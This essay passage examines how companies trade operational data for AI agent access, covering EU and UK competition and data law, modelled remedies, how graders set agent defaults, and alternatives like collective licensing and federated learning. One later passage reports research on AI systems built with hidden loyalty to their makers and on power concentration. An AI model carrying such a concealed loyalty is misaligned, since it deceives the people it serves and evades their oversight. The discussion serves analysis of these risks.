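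The Act covers AI providers only indirectly. Its list of services includes search engines, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but has no category for generative AI. A chatbot could count as a virtual assistant or a search engine if it worked like one. By mid-2024 the Commission had designated seven companies: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. It had not designated OpenAI or Anthropic.

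A provider that sells mainly to businesses would probably not meet the Act's usual threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission can still designate a service below that threshold after an investigation, and in November 2025 it began investigating whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services.

Even a gatekeeper could usually train on an insurer's traces without breaking Article 6(2), because it would be using them to sell agents to other insurers, which does not compete with the insurer. The rule would matter if the gatekeeper also sold insurance, or if it owned accounting firms and learned from independent accountants' records. The rule therefore protects a firm from a provider that enters its industry but does not stop a provider from passing the firm's skill on to its rivals.

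### The Data Act

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, addresses the contracts behind these bargains more directly and does not require the provider to be dominant. Under Article 13, an unfair term on data that one business imposes on another is not binding if the second business tried to negotiate it and could not change it. The law presumes a term unfair if it lets the stronger party use the other's data in a way that seriously harms the other's legitimate interests, especially when the data are commercially sensitive. It also presumes a term unfair if it keeps a firm from making adequate use of data the firm supplied or generated under the contract.

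Clauses in software vendors' standard terms are the most open to challenge, because a small customer has little chance of changing them. A firm on one of Atlassian's cheaper plans could argue that it had no real choice about sharing metadata. It would also have to show serious harm, which would be hard if Atlassian combines the data and removes names. A customer could also argue that a ban on training with the model outputs it generates unduly limits its use of its own data. No court seems to have tested either argument.

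However, Article 13 does not apply to a contract's main subject matter, or to whether the price is adequate for the data supplied. The half-price deal is therefore fairly safe if the parties openly agreed to the exchange as the core of the contract. A court could not use the article to decide that the insurer deserved a larger discount. The law protects a firm that gave up its data through a minor clause more than one that sold them too cheaply.

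The Data Act also requires cloud providers to help customers leave and to remove technical and contractual obstacles to leaving. Sofi notes that from January 2027, providers may no longer charge customers for taking their data out.

Ending those charges will help some customers, but it may not matter much for agents. Suppose $10,000 of the insurer's $300,000 switching cost was a charge for moving data. Without it, the current provider could charge about $96,700 a year more than an equally good rival over three years, down from $100,000. The larger cost of rebuilding and testing would remain. That work can be slow. FTC staff found signs that OpenAI was still moving to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after their partnership began, even with Microsoft's help.

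### Britain and open cases

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began reviewing the market for AI models in 2023. In April 2024 it reported more than 90 partnerships and investments between a few large technology companies and AI developers. It then examined several of them under merger law, including Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. In March 2025 it decided it could not investigate that deal as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control. A provider that takes a minority stake in a customer, as OpenAI did with Thrive Holdings, might fall outside merger law for a similar reason.

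The CMA's cloud inquiry recommended that the CMA consider investigating Amazon and Microsoft for "strategic market status", a designation that lets it write rules for a specific company. So far, according to Sofi, the CMA has relied on steps the two companies agreed to take on data charges and on making their systems work with others. It has also opened a separate investigation into Microsoft's business software.

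Google already has strategic market status in search. In January 2026 the CMA proposed letting publishers keep their content out of Google's AI summaries and out of training for its other AI models. Publishers could then withhold their content from Google's AI without giving up search traffic.

In December 2025 the European Commission opened an Article 102 case on whether Google uses publishers' articles and YouTube videos for AI without fair payment or a real chance to refuse. The case also covers Google's terms barring rival AI developers from training on YouTube videos. Of the open proceedings, this one probably involves the arrangement closest to trading company data for AI access, though publishers supply finished work and get traffic rather than AI tools in return.

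The Digital Markets Act requires Google to share anonymised search and click data with other search engines on fair terms. In January 2026, the European Commission opened another proceeding to specify which data Google must share, how it should anonymise them and whether AI chatbot providers can receive them.

### Three remedies and the half-price deal

The Google judgment requires Google to share data, the Amazon settlement limits what Amazon may do with data, and the Data Act makes it easier for customers to take their data elsewhere. Each would have a different effect on a deal that trades company data for AI access.

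Suppose the half-price deal is exclusive and the provider already has 10,000 claims files, while a rival has 400. On the learning curve used earlier, the provider's avoidable error is 1% and the rival's is 5%. As in the earlier pricing example, one insurer's traces are worth $50,000 a year to the provider, including $40,000 from keeping rivals behind. Serving the insurer costs $120,000, so the provider can charge as little as $70,000 without losing money.

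| Remedy | Lowest price without a loss | Rival's avoidable error |
|---|---|---|
| None | $70,000 | 5% |
| Forced sharing, free of charge | $110,000 | 1% |
| Forced sharing, with three rivals each paying $10,000 per insurer | $80,000 | 1% |
| Ban on training with customers' data | $120,000 | 5% |
| Portability, after one insurer moves 100 files to the rival | $70,000 while an insurer stays | 4.5% |

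Forced sharing helps rivals most, but if they get the data for free, the data are worth $40,000 less because they no longer keep rivals behind. The provider then has less reason to offer a discount, and an insurer that would save $100,000 a year with the agent would no longer buy it. If rivals pay for the data, the provider can still offer much of the discount. The regulator would have to set the fee carefully, since a high one would shut out the small rivals that most need the data.

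Forced sharing would have less effect on most current deals because they are not exclusive. It would mainly help rivals too small to negotiate with 100 insurers.

A ban on training ends the discount, but it doesn't narrow the gap unless the authority also orders the leader to retrain its models. The Washington state bill on staff emails raises a different issue because it is mainly meant to protect employees.

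A narrower limit like Amazon's, which bars the provider only from using the data to compete with its customers, could work better. In the earlier example of an independent accountant competing with the provider's affiliate, sharing data reduced the accountant's profit from 484 to 455. If the limit kept the affiliate's cost at 46, the accountant's profit would rise to 608. The affiliate would earn 215 instead of 455, so the provider would probably offer less for the data. The provider would also have a reason to evade the limit, and an authority would struggle to detect that.

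Portability mainly helps the insurer that wants to leave. Moving its 100 files reduces the rival's avoidable error only from 5% to about 4.5%. If 20 insurers moved, the error would fall to about 2%, so portability could eventually help a rival that has other ways to attract customers. But the insurer also needs the right to use the files it moves, which a ban on training with outputs would limit.

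### The objection to forced sharing

An insurer that lets one provider learn from its claims has not agreed to let five others do so, and one of them might own a stake in a competing insurer. Each additional copy of the claims gives hackers or careless staff another chance to expose claimants' medical details. If insurers expect their provider to pass on their files, some will refuse to share anything.

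Forced sharing can also weaken the provider's reason to collect data. Paying engineers to sit with adjusters and record their corrections is expensive, and a provider may not do it if its rivals get the results. Entrants may also try less hard, as they do in Hagiu and Wright's model.

Supporters can reply that a regulator can reduce these risks. In the Google case, recipients have to accept audits and meet security standards, and the Digital Markets Act requires Google to anonymise personal data before sharing them. A regulator could also limit sharing to older records, or to tasks and graders built from the records instead of the records themselves. Companies would also keep collecting some data whatever the rules are. Google needs to record clicks to run its search engine, so it would be unlikely to stop because competitors could see some of them.

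The reply is more convincing for search clicks than for claims files. Thousands of people may make the same search, so Google can share a total without revealing who clicked. A claims file describes one accident, and anonymising it could leave little worth learning. Experts' corrections also cost more to collect than clicks, so an order to share them is more likely to reduce the supply.

For claims files, an authority could get much of the benefit by striking out exclusivity clauses and bans on training with outputs, so that each insurer could choose to license complete traces to any provider it trusted. A small rival provider would still have to persuade enough insurers and pay them. But the insurers could check its security first, refuse a provider that owned one of their competitors, and earn something from each additional licence.

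## Who decides what agents learn to do

An insurer that licenses its claims files to several providers can help stop any one of them from pulling far ahead, but it gets no say in what they teach their agents. Each provider chooses which industries' records to collect, which firms' habits to use as examples, who writes the grader, what counts as a mistake, and which customers can buy the resulting skill. These choices also affect firms that never shared a record, because two well-run firms can handle the same request in opposite ways.

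### One refund request, two right answers

Suppose a customer tells a shop that an item arrived broken and asks for a refund. A shop that sells $40 lamps pays at once, while a shop that sells $900 watches asks for photographs, which a manager looks at before paying. At both shops, 5% of such requests are false, and a check that catches every false one costs $8 in staff time.

| | Lamp shop | Watch shop |
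|---|---|---|
| Average loss from refunding at once | $2 | $45 |
| Cost of checking first | $8 | $8 |
| Cheaper policy | Refund at once | Check first |

Suppose the lamp shop agrees to trade its data for AI access and the watch shop refuses. The provider turns the lamp shop's tickets into practice tasks. Its grader gives an agent 1 for refunding in its first reply and 0 for asking for proof, which fairly reflects how the lamp shop works. The provider then sells the resulting agent to both shops.

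The watch shop can write its own rule into the agent's instructions, and a capable agent will usually obey it. But the rule may cover broken watches and leave out parcels that never arrived. If 10% of the shop's 10,000 requests a year fall outside the rule, and the agent treats them the way it learned to treat lamps, each costs the shop $45 on average instead of $8. That adds $37,000 a year. The shop might not notice for months, because the agent would answer quickly and most of the customers would be honest and pleased.

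If the provider had learned only from the watch shop, the lamp shop would pay $8 instead of $2 in cases its own rule didn't cover, or $6,000 a year for the same number of requests. A firm that refuses to share protects its methods, but it also lets the firms that did share set the default.

Adding more firms helps only if the agent can see why their practices differ. Suppose nine in ten refund records come from shops that refund at once, like the lamp shop, and the provider has removed prices as commercially sensitive. An agent trained to imitate the records would refund at once about 90% of the time. An agent trained by reinforcement learning on the same records would get an average reward of 0.9 for always refunding and 0.1 for always checking, so it would learn to refund nearly every time and would rarely check as the watch shop does. With the prices left in, the agent could learn to compare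 the likely loss with the cost of a check. That rule would suit both shops, and also a furniture shop whose records nobody collected.

Both shops count only their own costs. If a grader also counted the trouble a check causes an honest customer, and put it at $40, checking would cost $8 + 0.95 × $40 = $46 at the watch shop, compared with $45 for refunding at once. Refunding at once would then be the better choice. A consumer group might well include the customer's trouble, but such groups don't usually write graders.

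The people who write the tasks are often experts at leading firms or the companies that make the software. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Brendan Foody, the chief executive of Mercor, describes a legal environment that his company built with lawyers from top firms. A solicitor who handles house sales in a small town might mark the same work differently. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, point to OpenAI's partnership with Shopify, which makes software for online shops, and think software companies in such partnerships often help create the tasks. If those tasks cover refunds, one vendor's idea of a good refund could affect how agents handle refunds at shops that use a different vendor.

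### Whose work the models learn from

Providers seldom publish the mix of records they train on. Barber and Denain interviewed or corresponded with 18 people at AI labs and the startups that supply them, and report that labs build environments themselves partly to keep their training priorities confidential. Their interviewees said that code and mathematics are still the most plentiful material, but that office tasks such as filing expense reports and updating customer records are growing quickly. One founder said labs look for work that is both valuable and quantifiable. In *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*, seanzcai names finance, healthcare and law as the office fields attracting investment in January 2026.

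Public tests of agents have a similar slant. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, matched tasks from 43 benchmarks to American occupations. Most of the tasks involve computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of workers. Management gets 1.4% of the examples although 88% of its work is digital, and law gets 0.3% although 70% of its work is digital. Wang and colleagues attribute this largely to convenience, since researchers prefer tasks with clear instructions and easily checked results. The benchmarks largely leave out dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs. They may also miss a recent shift in what labs buy privately.

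Brokers' requests are one indication of demand in the private market. Centific, which licenses business records to AI labs, is looking for approvals, exceptions and escalations in finance, healthcare, sales, human resources and customer service. It extracts them from 188 business applications. A repair shop that works by telephone and paper invoice has almost nothing to sell, even if its judgement about refunds is good. Archives from closed companies increase the share of data that comes from startups, and Newsroom America, citing Bloomberg, reports that SpaceX's AI unit was considering buying data from struggling ones. A startup may fail for reasons unrelated to how its staff handled tickets, but few startups have processed an insurance claim or run a warehouse.

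Figures on how people use AI are more complete. Anthropic reports that the ten most common tasks made up 19% of traffic on Claude.ai in February 2026, down from 24% in November 2025. Business use through the API was more concentrated, with ten tasks accounting for almost a third of it that November, much of it writing and changing code, according to iAfrica. PPC Land reports that the tasks people bring to Claude.ai belong to jobs that pay an average of $47.90 an hour, against $37.30 for all American jobs. Anthropic (2026) also finds heavier use in high-income countries. People have used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 49% of jobs, so many occupations appear in the data at least thinly.

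*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that American public companies that had bought ChatGPT Enterprise were much larger than those that had not. The median buyer had revenue of $2.3 billion and 2,934 employees, compared with $210 million and 424 for the median non-buyer. Across industries, most employee messages were about the same few things, chiefly documents, technical work and drafting. Early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user at their firm.

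OpenAI doesn't train on that traffic by default, so these figures show who uses the agents rather than whose work trains them. Usage corresponds more closely to training on consumer accounts, where training is the default. If providers learned from office use in proportion to its volume, junior staff at large firms would have more influence on what agents learn than the managers who check their work.

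The data that companies trade for AI access probably covers programmers and office workers at large firms in rich countries well, but managers, care workers, tradespeople and very small firms poorly. Agents will serve the latter groups less well, although a plumber whose methods no provider has recorded is also at less risk of an agent copying them.

### The arguments over who should hold the records

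The best argument for pooling records is how much a small firm would have to pay to train an agent on its own. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of one training task at $200 to $2,000, and the data company Mechanize estimates that a lab then spends about $2,400 on computing power to train on it. At those rates, 1,000 refund tasks would cost the watch shop between $2.6 million and $4.4 million. A smaller model would need less computing power, but few shops could afford even a tenth of that total, while most could afford to rent an agent that learned from thousands of other businesses.

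Labelbox says more than 1,000 companies license data through its Prism service. It assures them that the goal "is not to replicate your business" and that each dataset is a small part of a much larger whole. Labelbox earns money from the licences, and its assurance covers each firm's secrets but not the effect on an industry when thousands of firms sign. The licences are also exclusive by default, so only one lab's customers may benefit from each dataset. Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive environments cost labs four to five times as much as shared ones.

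Tom Chavez thinks firms should keep their know-how to themselves. He compares them with American newspapers, whose advertising revenue fell from $49 billion in 2005 to less than $10 billion in 2022. He argues that when the papers handed Google their advertising space, Google learned who read what and what advertisers would pay, until advertisers could reach the same readers elsewhere for less. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that one promoter of company data sales told WIRED they will become a more common source of company revenue than advertising.

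Chavez also argues that a provider can learn from customers' data even if it promises not to train models on it. OpenAI's contract lets the company use de-identified, combined data from business customers to improve its features, and the study by Chatterji and colleagues drew on 17 million of these customers' messages. Automated systems classified the messages, and no researcher read individual ones. Still, the study shows how much a provider can learn about an industry's work without training on it. Chavez also cites the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution a day after Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted results obtained partly with OpenAI's tools. OpenAI said a review had confirmed that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced its system. But it also said that rumours of a breakthrough had led it to put about 10,000 agents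 on the problem, so just knowing which problem someone was working on was valuable.

Chavez founded a company that sells privacy software, and his comparison with newspapers fits less well than he suggests. Papers also lost classified advertising to free websites and readers to other media, so refusing Google would not have saved them. A firm's knowledge can also leave with its staff. Centific warns prospective sellers that their former staff can already earn money from AI companies by recalling how they did their old jobs, often without the old employer's involvement. Even if the watch shop kept its tickets private, a retired manager could still tell an AI company which photographs to distrust.

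Workers complain that they rarely get to decide what happens to the judgement captured in company records. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) uses union contracts to argue that professional judgement can stay open to negotiation "rather than being treated as data available for unilateral reuse". It cites the American screenwriters' 2023 agreement, under which studios can't require writers to use AI, and the actors' rules on consent and pay for digital replicas. But *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that the writers' agreement left open whether studios may train models on their work. Spain's Riders Law, which gives worker representatives information about algorithms that affect working conditions, also deals more with AI used on workers than with AI trained on their work.

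Employers can argue that staff wrote these messages on paid time, and that a veto for each of 3,000 employees would stop nearly every sale. A union could negotiate once for all the employees, as the Spirit unions did over personal files. Centific offers employees optional paid work explaining their own anonymised records, but this gives them no vote on the sale.

Some researchers worry about political power as well as power within the firm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that advantages in data and computing power reinforce themselves, and that the resulting concentration will be "nearly impossible to reverse once established". *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that a few companies could gain abilities that only states have had, such as advanced cyberweapons, without the checks that democracies place on states. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains how a small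 lead could grow even if everyone follows the same path. A follower that is always one year behind trails by one year's growth, so the leader is 10% ahead when growth is 10% a year and 40% ahead if growth speeds up to 40%.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how leaders of an AI project could build systems with a hidden loyalty to themselves, and says that "an entire AI workforce could be derived from just a few compromised systems" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). The danger is greatest where the leaders have replaced their employees with such systems, because fewer people would be left to object. Operational data matters here because agents learn to do the employees' jobs from records of office work. On a smaller scale, a provider that quietly changed its refund grader could alter how thousands of shops treat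 their customers in the same week, which no single shop manager could do.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the best reply. It accepts that concentrated access could give a few organisations disproportionate authority, but argues that this alone does not establish catastrophe. Anyone predicting a catastrophe has to explain how influence turns harmful and why courts, elections and other means of correction fail. Spreading capable agents widely has risks too, because nobody may be able to monitor them all. Evidence from the business market so far also weighs against irreversible concentration, since OpenAI's share of model usage halved in about a year and a half. But the companies that gained were other large providers, and correction can be slow. A panellist remarked that "antitrust moves slowly" in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272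 experts.

### Specifications, computing power and release

All of these arguments are based on the assumption that whoever holds the data controls the agents. Providers can also set behaviour in other ways, most visibly through a written specification. OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries in the Spec, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both.

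In the refund example, the watch shop is in the developer's position, so its written rule should override anything the agent learned from lamp records. Under the Spec, the model should handle cases the rule leaves out by considering context, such as how the shop has decided earlier requests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that the model should also ask when it is unsure what someone wants. An agent that did this perfectly would ask the watch shop a few questions a week instead of costing it $37,000 a year, wherever its training records came from.

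But a model has to learn to follow the Spec, and OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect it. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they do not teach the model how to handle hard cases. When a parcel is missing and the courier record is ambiguous, for example, the agent is likely to fall back on the habits its graders rewarded. The Spec therefore does more to limit the influence of data when instructions are clear than in the hard cases where experienced staff are most useful.

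The Spec doesn't spread the power to decide very far either. According to Mowshowitz, it remains the only source of instructions that neither developers nor users can override, and OpenAI writes it. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it does not want control of AI concentrated in the hands of a few. Publishing the Spec helps, because anyone can compare a model's behaviour with the stated rules and complain, which nobody outside the provider can do with a private grader.

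Spending suggests that computing power is a bigger constraint than data. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, and a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year. Google's $10 million for the Spirit archive is about 0.05% of OpenAI's projected spending. A rival that obtained every record OpenAI holds would still need the computing power to train on them. But price doesn't measure importance, and Barber and Denain also describe the supply of good tasks as a key bottleneck, because a lab that trains on poor ones wastes computing power.

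A provider can also decide who gets a model at all. OpenAI withheld future models from Cursor after SpaceX bought the company, a decision unrelated to data from Cursor's customers. Data seems to be one of several sources of influence, and the large providers have all of them. Data is unusual mainly because customer firms hold the raw material and can bargain with it, which they can't do with chips or the Spec.

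### Other ways to build capable agents

Firms that want a say in what agents learn can license their records as a group. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues that a body representing pooled data has bargaining power that its members lack on their own. It also explains that publishing the records would not help much, because public information most benefits whoever is best able to exploit it. If 500 watch shops posted their refund tickets online, for example, the AI provider with the most computing power would gain the most. By licensing the tickets together, the shops could insist that the provider keep price bands in the data and test its agents on expensive goods with a grader the shops had written.

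In music, ASCAP has licensed its members' songs in one package for a century. Since 1941 it has done so under an American antitrust settlement, because rivals who set a price together can break competition law. American insurers offer a closer precedent. Their rating bureaus combined in 1971 to form the Insurance Services Office, which pooled members' loss records and returned statistics that small insurers could not have compiled alone. A federal law that partly exempts insurance from antitrust rules helped. The office became a for-profit company in 1997, and its parent, Verisk, listed on the stock market in 2009. A pool can turn into the kind of private data owner its members wanted to avoid, unless they settle early who controls it and whether anyone can sell it.

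JoinData, a Dutch cooperative, is a more modest version for farmers. It lets each farmer decide which companies may receive data from their farm, but that is different from negotiating a price or writing a grader for all of them.

Firms can also train a shared model without moving their records, a method called federated learning. Each firm trains a copy of the model on its own machines and sends back only the changes to the parameters, which a coordinator combines. Between 2019 and 2022, ten pharmaceutical companies used this method in a project called MELLODDY, training on more than 2.6 billion confidential measurements of how chemical compounds behave. The companies shared the main body of the model, but each kept the final part private. That part made predictions for the company's own tests. Every company's predictions improved, though the gains shrank as the data grew.

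Refunds would suit the same division. The shops could share the part that reads a complaint and finds the order, while each keeps the part that decides whether to pay. But predicting how a compound behaves is much simpler than running an agent, and ten drug companies had the engineers and a common need. Federated learning also doesn't settle who owns the shared model. If an AI provider coordinates the training and keeps the model, the firms have protected their files but still given away much of what can be learned from them. Even the parameter changes can reveal something about the records used to produce them.

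Larger firms can adapt an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone may download, and write the grader themselves. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. SemiAnalysis says user data let Cursor and Windsurf, another coding company, train competitive models without a large lab's resources. Foody also reports large gains on specialised tasks from modest computing power, though his company, Mercor, sells the training environments. A retail chain could adapt a model this way to handle refunds, keep its records, and decide for itself what counts as a mistake. It would still depend on another company to release the next open model, and would start from that company's defaults.

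Small firms will mostly have to rely on contracts. Centific writes a seller's exclusions into the code that extracts the records, and the seller approves an anonymised sample before any records leave. Labelbox offers licences for specific workflows or older data, with a share of the revenue from later use. Terms that take effect before the transfer are much easier to check than promises about what happens afterwards. The watch shop can check that the sample contains price bands and no customer names, but not whether a lab used the tickets only to teach agents to handle refunds, or whether the revenue share covers every model trained on them.
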